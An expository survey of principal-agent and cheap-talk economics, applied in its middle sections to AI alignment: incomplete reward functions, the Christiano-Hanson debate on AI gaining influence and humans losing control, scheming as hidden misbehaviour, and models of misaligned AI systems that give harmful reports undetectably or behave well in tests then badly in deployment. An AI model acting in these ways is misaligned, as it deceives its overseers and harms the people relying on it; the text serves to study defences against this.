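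Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. Suppose the contractor will happily work eight hours a day for a flat wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and detail. Suppose also that the job's value is the product of the hours spent on each. With a flat wage, the owner can ask for four hours of each, which gives a value of 16. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends all his time on speed and the value falls to 0.

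The flat wage is therefore best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the owner can measure speed perfectly. The result is this strong because an hour on either task is equally tiring and the house is worthless without attention to detail. If working on one task made the other easier, a bonus for the measured task could improve both.

Principals have other ways to direct effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. They also suggest limiting a worker's other activities when the results of the job are hard to measure. Companies seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives.

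The same concern applies to proposals to pay AI systems by results. Dütting and colleagues suggest that a system that writes marketing material could be paid according to profit or audience engagement instead of the amount of text it processes. If engagement is easy to measure and accuracy isn't, paying for engagement would encourage the system to sacrifice accuracy, provided it responds to pay at all.

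### Contracts with gaps

Nobody can write a complete contract, which would avoid these problems by stating what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare real contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes when an AI system is trained. People who write contracts overlook some circumstances, find others too expensive to cover, and leave out whatever a court couldn't verify. Designers of reward functions overlook things too, and they can't reward a quality they don't know how to make a system recognise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard gaps in reward functions as unavoidable, and not simply the result of bad engineering.

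They illustrate this with a robot that earns rewards only for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but laws and customs supply the missing terms, and she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

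Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need similar support from outside the reward function. A system would have to predict what the community would condemn and count that condemnation as a cost. Prediction alone would not be enough, since a system could predict that people would object to an action and still give their objection no weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't propose programming in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

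### The dispute about more capable agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as higher profits or less reported crime, while people get less of what they actually want. In his scenario, some systems also come to seek influence, and humans eventually lose control. The pursuit of easily measured goals resembles the problem of the remodelling contractor on the scale of a whole society.

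The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that research on agency does not support such fears. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more of what the agent knows and does is hidden, when results are noisier, and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and typically predict modest losses. Hanson expects those losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of what agents do. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. In his view, people who think AI is radically different need to show why.

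The bonus formula partly supports Hanson's claim. If a job becomes twice as valuable and takes twice as much effort, the rent also doubles. But the rent rose from 1.7 to 7 when careless work became harder to detect, even though the job didn't change. Hanson limits his claim to "other things equal", and they may not be equal if a more capable agent is also better at making careless work look careful.

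In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson argue that the research provides little evidence about AI risk in either direction. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large agency rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents and use them to gain influence, and the main harm would come later, when humans had a smaller share of influence over the future or came into conflict with the systems. Agency models measure what an agent earns from a job but don't cover what she does with her earnings.

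Carlier and Davidson also question how far the existing models apply. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in the models' assumptions can also change their conclusions, as the unknown shortcut did above. And nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and can decline to hire, so hiring never leaves him worse off on average. These models therefore exclude catastrophes caused by actions he hadn't imagined.

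The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action. He thought economists might have given such models little attention because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumption. A defender of Hanson could answer that human agents also do things their principals never thought of, and that if this caused most losses in practice, economists would have had good reason to study it.

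Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, consider a principal who doesn't realise that the agent has chosen which of her abilities to show him. Suppose a job is worth 10 to him and costs her 2. If he can't verify her costs, she can act as though the job cost her just under 10. He pays her that much, and she keeps almost the entire gain of 8. Even if he can check the cost of every method she reveals, she can still secure at least 37% of the largest possible gain by choosing what to reveal. Deng and Li assume that he can verify how often each result occurs, so he does get the results he pays for, and the most he can lose is what he hoped to gain from hiring her.

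Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) discusses Hanson's example of the child monarch. Edward V of England was deposed, and probably killed, by the uncle appointed to protect him. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, so Hanson's argument works only if institutions will be able to punish AI systems too. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones. That is a fair criticism of the list as evidence about gaps in ability, but the cases do show that a principal can lose far more than an agency rent.

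Carlier and Davidson agree that most models assume enforceable contracts, and that this assumption would be implausible if AI systems became too powerful to punish. But they expect people to stop using systems that they can't hold to an agreement. That would protect people only if they discovered the problem while they could still stop using the systems.

Hanson also argued that it was too early to work on the problem, since no one yet knew what powerful AI would look like. This argument has weakened because researchers can now study capable AI agents directly.

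### AI systems that delegate to each other

In many current systems, one AI model divides a task among several others and combines their answers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the supervising model is a principal in the economists' sense. Each of the other models works from text the supervisor hasn't read, and the supervisor can't interpret their internal calculations. Experiments also suggest that models sometimes pursue goals nobody assigned them.

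Rauba and colleagues apply two standard categories from economics to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. A system that works against its instructions while hiding what it does is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well until people trust it and deploy it is a case of adverse selection, because it conceals what kind of agent it is. Monitoring and pay for results address moral hazard, while adverse selection calls for tests that a badly motivated agent would fail.

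Rauba and colleagues respond to the objection that AI systems may not be rational. They argue that developers train these systems to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may suit AI systems better than it suits people. But a bonus offered for one objective may not influence a system trained to optimise another, and Rauba and colleagues leave the design of workable incentives to future research.

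They also consider the objection that better technology could let a supervisor see everything. They argue that even with full access, a human supervisor might need longer to check the work than to do it, and would then have no reason to delegate. If he checks less to save time, careless work will more often look successful, and preventing it will require a larger bonus.

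## Theory of advisers whose interests are unknown

The models discussed so far assume that the principal knows the expert's bias and can allow for it. But an investor may not know whether his financial adviser is looking after him or selling stock that her firm wants to get rid of. He then has to judge the adviser as well as the advice, and an adviser who expects this has a reason to change what she says.

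### Building trust and cashing in on it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a principal who is unsure of an expert's motives and can learn about them only from her behaviour. An expert becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Even an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the principal's, may therefore give good advice until she gains more by using her reputation to mislead the principal.

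Suppose an investor will make two decisions, the first with 1 at stake and the second with 10. He gains the stake if he follows good advice, loses it if he follows bad advice, and gets 0 if he ignores the adviser. He thinks there is a 70% chance that she is a friend, who always tells the truth. Otherwise she is an enemy, who gains whatever he loses. After each decision he finds out whether the advice was good.

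An enemy who misleads the investor on the small decision gains 1, but he never listens to her again. If she advises him honestly on that decision, she loses 1 but can then gain 10 by lying about the large one, so she does that. The investor understands this and still follows her advice both times, since a 70% chance of gaining 10 outweighs a 30% chance of losing it. But he learns nothing from her good record, because a friend and an enemy would both have given good advice on the small decision.

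If both stakes were 1, an enemy would gain nothing by waiting, so she would mislead him straight away, and he could safely trust any adviser who didn't. A good record is informative only if an enemy would have found it worthwhile to mislead him earlier.

An adviser who starts with less trust can't rely on this plan. Suppose the investor thinks there is a 40% chance that his adviser is a friend. If enemies always gave good advice on the small decision, he would ignore her advice on the large one. In equilibrium, an enemy misleads him on the small decision a third of the time, so good advice raises his estimate that she is a friend to 50%. He then follows her advice on the large decision a fifth of the time, which is just often enough to make early honesty as profitable for an enemy as lying.

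In some relationships, one side can also choose the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that the stakes then grow over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. In its model the principal knows how large the conflict is and the adviser doesn't, the reverse of Sobel's case.

### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Concern for reputation can lead even an adviser who shares the decision maker's interests to lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist and concludes that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she says so, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and give less weight to her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend the policy just so that she can be useful later.

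The same thing can happen to a financial adviser. In Morris's model, a good adviser wants what the investor wants, and a bad one always wants him to invest more. Suppose the investor thinks the two types are equally likely, and the adviser's information about an asset is right 75% of the time. Good advisers report it honestly, and bad ones always say "buy". After seeing how the asset performed, the investor revises his opinion of the adviser.

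| Her advice | How the asset performs | Chance that she is a good adviser |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | Well | 43% |
| "Buy" | Badly | 20% |
| "Don't buy" | Well or badly | 100% |

A good adviser damages her reputation by recommending the asset, even when she turns out to be right, because bad advisers recommend it more often. When she thinks the asset is worth buying, she has to weigh a better decision now against more influence later. With these numbers, she would lie only if the next decision mattered about twelve times as much to her as this one.

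Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough, the adviser conveys no information in the first period. When good advisers say "buy" less often, saying it becomes less persuasive and more damaging to an adviser's reputation, so bad advisers also have less reason to say it. Eventually both kinds of adviser give the same advice. The investor then decides without information that a well-meaning adviser had and wanted him to use, though he doesn't invest too little on average, because he allows for good advisers' reluctance to say "buy".

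Reputation can also benefit the principal, because it can restrain a bad adviser and because an adviser's record may help him tell whether she is good or bad. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. If the current decision matters more to the principal than the later one, there is an equilibrium in which good advisers tell the truth and he gains from keeping track of reputations. But in one of Morris's numerical examples, a bad adviser still lies most of the time if her reputation is very good or very poor, because one more report will hardly change it.

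Honest advisers are most likely to avoid recommendations that bad advisers favour when the advice rests on an expert's judgement and bad advisers are known to lean one way. The enemy in Sobel's model does not create this problem, because she wants the wrong action in every state and so has no favourite recommendation. The problem also disappears if advisers can later prove what they knew.

### Limiting what an AI system may use

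Someone who uses an AI system only once can't build up a record of how it behaves. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much information he should let the system use when he doesn't know whether it is aligned (shares his aims).

Suppose a hospital director must decide which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The director knows that 40% of patients need the treatment but not which ones. Without further information he treats nobody, because treating everybody would give −0.2 per patient.

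He can let the AI system use an additional attribute of the patients, such as the timing of their irregular heartbeats. He knows how common the attribute is, but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The system has this information and reports what share of each group needs treatment. He then treats every group where the reported share is at least half. An aligned system reports the true shares, while a misaligned one reports the shares that do the most harm without contradicting what he already knows.

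Suppose the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and that everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment while no one in the larger group does.

| Report | Share of smaller group needing treatment | Share of larger group needing treatment | Share of all patients | Director's payoff per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned system (true) | 100% | 0% | 40% | +0.4 |
| Misaligned system (false) | 0% | 67% | 40% | −0.6 |

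The false report leads him to treat everyone in the larger group, none of whom need treatment. He can't detect the lie from his records, because they show how many patients need treatment but not which group they are in. The report implies the correct total, since two-thirds of 60% is also 40%.

If the chance that the system is aligned is p, relying on it gives him

- 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6

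With these two outcomes, relying on the system is better than ignoring it only if p is above 60%. But the director can do better at some values of p by choosing an attribute that singles out a small group.

Suppose the attribute picks out slightly less than 20% of patients and doesn't distinguish among the rest. If he treats the patients it picks out, he gains almost 0.2 if they all need treatment and loses almost 0.2 if none do. A misaligned system can't get him to treat the others, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. They make up more than 80% of patients, so this would imply that more than 40% of all patients need it. He knows from his records that this is false, so the records now limit how much harm the system can do.

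| Chance that the system is aligned | Expected payoff with a group just under 20% | Expected payoff with a group of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.20 |

He should therefore use the 40% group if the chance of alignment is above two-thirds, the small group if it is between a half and two-thirds, and no attribute if it is lower. An intermediate group would be a mistake. If the attribute picked out 30% of patients, a misaligned system could get him to treat the other 70%, of whom as few as one in seven might need treatment. The worst outcome would then be −0.5 and the best only +0.3.

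The safe group is smaller when patients are more evenly divided. If 48% needed treatment, the safe group would have to contain less than 4% of patients. If fewer than a third needed treatment, a misaligned system could never get the larger group treated, and the director should rely fully on the system whenever it was more likely than not to be aligned.

Fudenberg and Liang also consider a director who can limit how informative an attribute might be. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the system is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. His best choice is an attribute that might prove that some patients need treatment but could never show that fewer than 16% of any group need it. A misaligned system then can't direct the treatment to a group in which nobody benefits. He gains 0.16 in the best case and loses 0.11 in the worst. Without such a limit, he could at best break even. Relying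 on the system is worthwhile as long as the chance of alignment is above about 29%. But he would have to be sure of the 16% figure, even though he doesn't know how the attribute relates to need.

The 60% threshold also depends on the attribute being very informative. If the attribute were unrelated to need, an aligned system would add nothing, but a misaligned one could still get the larger group treated and leave him 0.12 worse off per patient. A director who thinks the attribute might be unrelated to need should require a higher chance of alignment, and he may misjudge that chance. On the other hand, in the model he must act on every report as if it were true. If he had some idea of how the attribute relates to need, he could discount implausible reports. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems to future work.

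### Tests that look like real use

The director could also test the system before using it. If a misaligned system can distinguish tests from real use, it can behave well in every test and badly afterwards, so he learns nothing when it passes. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies the case where the system can't distinguish them and doesn't remember earlier tests. A developer might create these conditions by running identical copies of the system in situations that look alike.

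In their model, the system chooses between a good action and a bad one, and cares only about real use. Suppose a misaligned system gains 1 from the bad action and loses 1 from the good action, and gets 0 if the principal never uses it. He runs one test and uses the system only if it passes. As the test and the real task look the same, the system must behave well with the same probability, g, in both. It passes with probability g, and its expected payoff is

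- g × [(1 − g) − g] = g(1 − 2g)

This is highest when g is ¼, so a quarter of misaligned systems pass. If the principal requires a system to pass five tests out of five, a misaligned system behaves well more often, about 42% of the time, but has only a 1.3% chance of passing all five. With enough tests, the principal catches almost every misaligned system.

Tests are less likely to catch a misaligned system if it loses nothing by behaving well. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned system neither gains nor loses by writing secure code, its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it introduces about ten security flaws on average. With 10,000 tests,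 it would misbehave less often and introduce only about one flaw on average after passing, but its chance of passing would still be about 37%.

A principal may even want to use a system he knows to be misaligned. Suppose the system gains 4 from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, while the principal loses 1 from the bad action and gains 1 from the good one. The system is better off being used than rejected as long as it takes the good action less than 80% of the time. If he runs many tests and sets the pass mark just below 80%, misaligned systems will behave well at about that rate, and each will be worth about 0.6 to him. Unlike catching misaligned systems, this requires him to commit to rejecting those that fail. Otherwise he would use them anyway, since they behave well often enough to be worth having, and they would have no reason to behave well.

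Chen and colleagues conclude that the method suits tasks that a developer can simulate convincingly, that matter to the system only in real use, and whose results people can evaluate. The method allows the system to see some clues about whether it is in a test, provided each clue also appears in tests often enough. If something occurs only in real use, a misaligned system may be able to wait for it. Kovařík and colleagues show that adding tests may then make no difference.

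An uninformed principal will probably find evaluating the results the hardest requirement to meet. The model assumes that he always recognises a bad action in a test, but a patient who can't recognise bad advice won't detect it through tests. Chen and colleagues give a mathematical proof as an example of work that is easy to check, but doubt that people could evaluate long-term plans as reliably.

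### When a misaligned expert is still worth using

A principal may do better by delegating to an expert even if he can't establish that she is aligned with him. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that he should weigh the expert's alignment against her accuracy and her reach, meaning the options she has that he lacks.

In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it shut. On his own, he opens it and expects to gain 2. The expert learns one amount that is not in the box. If she shared his aims, delegating to her would raise his expected gain to 2.33. But she is equally likely to value opening the box by 4 more than he does or by 3 less, so she opens it either too often or too rarely for him. His expected gain from delegating is therefore only 1.92, slightly less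 than he gets by deciding alone. Delegating could become the better choice if the expert had the same possible biases but slightly better information.

Universal delegation, in which the principal would hand over any decision, requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is possible only if the principal would agree with the expert's ranking of any two options after learning exactly what she believed and wanted. If he would still disagree about one pair, he might face a decision that depended on that disagreement, and delegating it would leave him worse off. The theorem assumes that a wide range of decisions is possible.

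The principal can tolerate disagreement when the range is narrow. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it is certain to rain and at 40% on days when it is certain not to. The principal, who puts the chance at 50%, will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the ticket costs between 40 and 60 cents, the forecaster always makes the right choice. At any other price, she makes the same choice he would have made alone. He should therefore let her decide, even though on a day when it is certain to rain, she would refuse to pay 90 cents for a ticket that he would buy if he knew her forecast.

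An expert's reach, the range of options open to her, can matter more than her accuracy or alignment. In another example, the principal will face one of three equally likely boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. He would leave the third shut, so he expects to gain 0.67. An expert with the same information and aims would face one of five equally likely boxes, the same three plus two worth 2.5 and 5. Delegating to her gives him 1.9 on average, so he would gain even if she charged a fee of 1. If she were hostile, she would open only the box worth −1.67, and he would lose 0.33 on average. Herrmann and colleagues point out that it can make sense to delegate even to a hostile expert if her worst option is better for the principal than his best. But greater reach may also give her access to much worse options.

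To apply this framework, the principal needs some idea of how likely the expert is to have various aims and abilities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that he could learn this by sometimes delegating and sometimes deciding for himself, though they consider this less suitable when the stakes are high. In their simulations, the principal settles on the better choice because each expert's way of deciding stays fixed. But an expert like Sobel's enemy would serve him well in every low-stakes trial, then mislead him once he trusted her with an important decision.

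## Laboratory experiments with human experts

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely observe what an expert knew or how far her interests differed from her client's. In an experiment, they control both by showing one participant a number and paying her by a formula that builds in a bias. They then compare what she reports with what she saw. The participants are usually students playing for small sums.

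### Advice from one expert

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk with 92 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each round, a computer drew a state from the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the expert, who sent the principal a message naming one of those numbers. The principal then chose an action from 1 to 9. The principal earned most if the action matched the state, while the expert earned most if it exceeded the state by the expert's bias. Both knew the bias. No two participants met more than once.

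The table gives the prediction for the most informative equilibrium, then the result. A correlation of 1 means that two things moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Expert's bias | Correlation of state and message | Correlation of message and action | Correlation of state and action | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110 / 102 |
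| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95 / 94 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87 / 84 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 | 72 / 66 |

Experts with larger biases told principals less, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, experts revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and principals relied on them more. When the bias was 4, this trust left principals with 66 points on average, although they could have earned 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Experts earned 37 instead of the predicted 29.

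The messages contained useful information, but principals used it badly. When an expert with a bias of 4 said "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases, and the average state was 3.25. A principal who knew this would have chosen 3 and expected about 80 points, compared with 70 for taking the message at face value.

Cai and Wang explain the results by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest expert tells the truth, and the simplest principal believes her. A more calculating expert expects to be believed, so she names the action she wants. A principal who expects this subtracts her bias from the message, and an expert who expects the subtraction says "9" in every state. About three-quarters of the participants consistently fitted one of these types. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, note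 that few were of the simplest type and that "9" was by far the most common message. Much of the extra information therefore seems to have come from experts who exaggerated predictably, rather than from honest ones. For example, an expert who sees 1 and adds her bias of 4 says "5", which fits the pattern above.

Practice made little difference in Cai and Wang's experiment, where behaviour showed no clear trend over 31 rounds even though participants learned the true state after each one. Giving experts less accurate information made no noticeable difference either, which suggests that principals were not simply deferring to anyone who knew more. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same excess of communication among Taiwanese participants, though behaviour came closer to the theory in a simpler game with three states. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in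 experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments provide little or no evidence that experts report in intervals, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. Experts tend instead to add something to the true number.

Some experts also seem to dislike lying. Wang, Spezio and Camerer, whose work Blume, Lai and Lim describe, filmed experts' eyes and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. The cause could be guilt, or just the effort of working out a lie. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, a leader knew whether the value of a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and did best if a follower could not tell intermediate from high. Leaders who could send only precise messages often lied by calling an intermediate value high. When vague messages were available, leaders used those instead. Because leaders were precise about high and low values,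 followers could have inferred that a vague message meant an intermediate value, but they failed to do so.

Principals' misplaced trust can increase sales without making a market work better. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz studied sellers who knew an asset's quality and buyers who did not. The two sides' interests conflicted so strongly that sellers' claims should have had no effect. But more sales took place when sellers could make claims, mainly because gullible buyers bid too much, often more than the asset was worth.

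### Keeping or giving up the decision

If experts reveal more than the theory predicts, a principal has less reason to delegate. Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, used two games to test whether principals delegate or keep the decision and hear the expert's advice. In the first, the principal did better to keep the decision than to delegate it, whether or not the advice was informative. Principals almost always kept the decision, and experts told the truth. In the second, advice should have been worthless and delegation was the better choice, as in Dessein's theory when the bias is moderately large. Principals chose delegation significantly more often than advice, but a substantial minority kept the decision. Lai and Lim conclude that these principals expected experts to be less than fully strategic and to reveal some information. Some experts did, so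 these principals had some reason not to delegate.

People may also value control for its own sake. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, used a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which both sides can investigate projects. Participants often kept authority when they would have earned more by giving it up. Those in control also put in more effort than was profitable for them, and many subordinates put in less. A principal who kept authority therefore lost some of the expert's initiative as well as the gain from delegating.

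People may keep a decision because they fear what the other person will do or because they value control itself. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separated these two motives. Principals stated the minimum effort they would require from an agent before delegating, the level at which keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive. The same principals then faced the two resulting gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. On average, they valued the lottery from delegation more highly, which means they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

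*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) let principals limit which projects the expert could choose. The expert knew which of four states had occurred. In three of them, both sides wanted the same project, which was A, B or C depending on the state. In the fourth, their interests conflicted because project A paid the principal 120 and the expert 10, project C paid the principal 10 and the expert 120, and project B paid each 80.

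Suppose the chance of conflict is 40% and the other three states are equally likely. A principal who delegates fully can expect a payoff of 60, because the expert chooses C whenever there is a conflict. If he forbids C, he can expect 70, because the expert then chooses the compromise in a conflict. If he permits only A, he can expect 64. In theory, he should delegate fully when the chance of conflict is below 30%, forbid C when it is between 30% and about 48%, and permit only A when it is higher.

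Principals who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But the choice between delegating and asking for advice showed no significant steady trend as conflict became more likely, and many principals kept the decision. Experts who advised almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. Advice was therefore more informative than in the equilibria where experts and principals don't randomise, especially when conflict was likely.

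Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of credulous principals could produce this pattern. An expert who might be believed has reason to keep her claims meaningful, so that she can guide the principal when their interests agree. Ottaviani similarly argues that naive investors limit an adviser's exaggeration. In both cases, a few trusting listeners can change what strategic experts say to everyone. The evidence for Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's explanation is indirect, and separate tests of experts' aversion to lying and principals' credulity did not strongly predict how the same people behaved in the main experiment.

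### Combining advice from several experts

Lai, Lim and Wang tested Battaglini's method, in which the principal asks each expert only about matters on which he can trust her. They used four possible states, arranged in two rows and two columns. Blume, Lai and Lim report that principals generally identified the state more often with two experts than with one. Principals did best when each expert could speak only about the dimension on which she could be trusted. When the researchers removed one of the four states, so that some pairs of reports could no longer both be true, participants followed the predicted strategies less often. Every version of the game with two experts had an equilibrium that fully revealed the state, so these limits on messages and states would have made no difference if participants had always played the best equilibrium.

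Vespa and Wilson found that principals had trouble combining information across issues. Their experiment used two circles, each with 360 possible positions, and the principal had to choose a point on each. Battaglini's model predicted behaviour fairly well when one expert could be trusted about the first circle and the other about the second. In another version, mathematically a rotation of the first, each expert could be trusted only about a particular combination of the two, as with the doctors who both wanted more surgery and more radiation. In that version, experts did not fully reveal what they knew and exaggerated in the directions they favoured.

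On a single issue, principals can sometimes do well by simply averaging experts' messages, without working out what each expert wants. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon, groups of two experts and one principal played 24 or 32 rounds. The state was a whole number between −100 and 100, messages could range from −150 to 150, and each expert's bias was private. Averaging worked well for principals, but experts exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication gradually broke down.

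Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, compared two ways for a principal to use a pair of biased experts. Under an open rule, the principal heard both and could take any action. Under a closed rule, he could only approve one expert's proposal or keep a fixed status quo. The experts gave useful information under both rules, but less when their biases were more extreme.

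Principals in these experiments gained from a second expert, but usually less than is possible in theory. They did better when the structure of the problem made it clear which expert to believe on each issue than when they had to work that out from the experts' incentives.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

In most of these experiments the principal knows the expert's bias from the start, whereas a real client may learn of it only if the expert discloses it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, others if it was high. Some of the people with conflicted advisers learned how their advisers were paid.

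Advisers gave higher figures when their conflict was disclosed. Their clients discounted the figures, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and did worse than clients who were not told about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the increase. An adviser who expects a discount may inflate her figure to offset it, as the expert in Crawford and Sobel's model would. She may also feel freer to exaggerate once her client has been warned.

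Disclosure can cause the harm that Cain and colleagues found, but later experiments found that its effect depends on how conflicts are disclosed and whether advisers can avoid them. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would imply that they thought her corrupt. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein (*Nothing to Declare*, 2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and found that those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. In an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2013), disclosure made little difference either way.

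Disclosure also relies on an adviser knowing when her advice is biased. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they examined the investments, and others only after they had formed a view. Those who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that paid the commission. The researchers argue that these advisers could persuade themselves it was the better choice, which was harder for those who had already judged the investments on their merits. If so, an aversion to lying would not restrain such advisers, because they believe their own advice.

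### Experts who sell the treatment

Dulleck and colleagues tested whether liability or verifiability alone is enough to make a repair market work well. Participants traded for 16 rounds in groups of four mechanics and four drivers. As in the theoretical example, repairs cost 2 or 6 and a working car was worth 10, but anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

In half of the experiment, the computer matched each driver with one mechanic. Without liability or verifiability, no repairs should have taken place. A driver who expected to always get the small repair would pay at most 3, leaving the mechanic a profit of 1, which is less than she would get by refusing to trade. With either protection, every driver should have traded and received the right repair. In the other half, drivers could compare all four mechanics' prices and choose a mechanic, so some trade should have occurred even without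 protection.

The table gives the results for drivers who could not recognise mechanics from earlier rounds. Undertreatment is given as a share of large faults, and overtreatment and overcharging as shares of small ones. A dash means the rules made that kind of cheating impossible.

| Protection | Drivers choose the mechanic | Trade | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
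|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | No | 82% | – | 2% | 75% | 84% |
| Verifiability | No | 50% | 60% | 5% | – | 16% |
| Both | No | 82% | – | 3% | – | 81% |
| None | Yes | 73% | 73% | 8% | 79% | 13% |
| Liability | Yes | 99% | – | 6% | 70% | 92% |
| Verifiability | Yes | 88% | 53% | 13% | – | 34% |
| Both | Yes | 98% | – | 12% | – | 88% |

Liability worked almost as well as predicted. Mechanics still overcharged for most small repairs, but their two prices were usually close, so this cost drivers little. When the computer matched drivers with mechanics, verifiability alone worked no better than no protection. Drivers in both markets earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

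Verifiability failed partly because mechanics chose the wrong prices. It protects drivers only if both repairs are equally profitable, and mechanics posted such prices only about 4% of the time. They most often posted 6 for a small repair and 8 for a large one. These prices reward undertreatment, because the mechanic earns 4 from a small repair and only 2 from a large one. They still look fair if the mechanic is honest, since each side then gains 3 on average.

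Even when both repairs were equally profitable, 40% of drivers with small faults received the large repair. If the small repair is priced at 4 and the large one at 8, for example, the mechanic earns 2 from either, but a driver with a small fault gains 6 from the small repair and only 2 from the large one. A mechanic who resents earning less than her customer can therefore equalize their gains by doing the large repair, without reducing her own earnings. In a companion study with fixed prices, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck found that only a minority of experts acted as if they cared solely about their own earnings.

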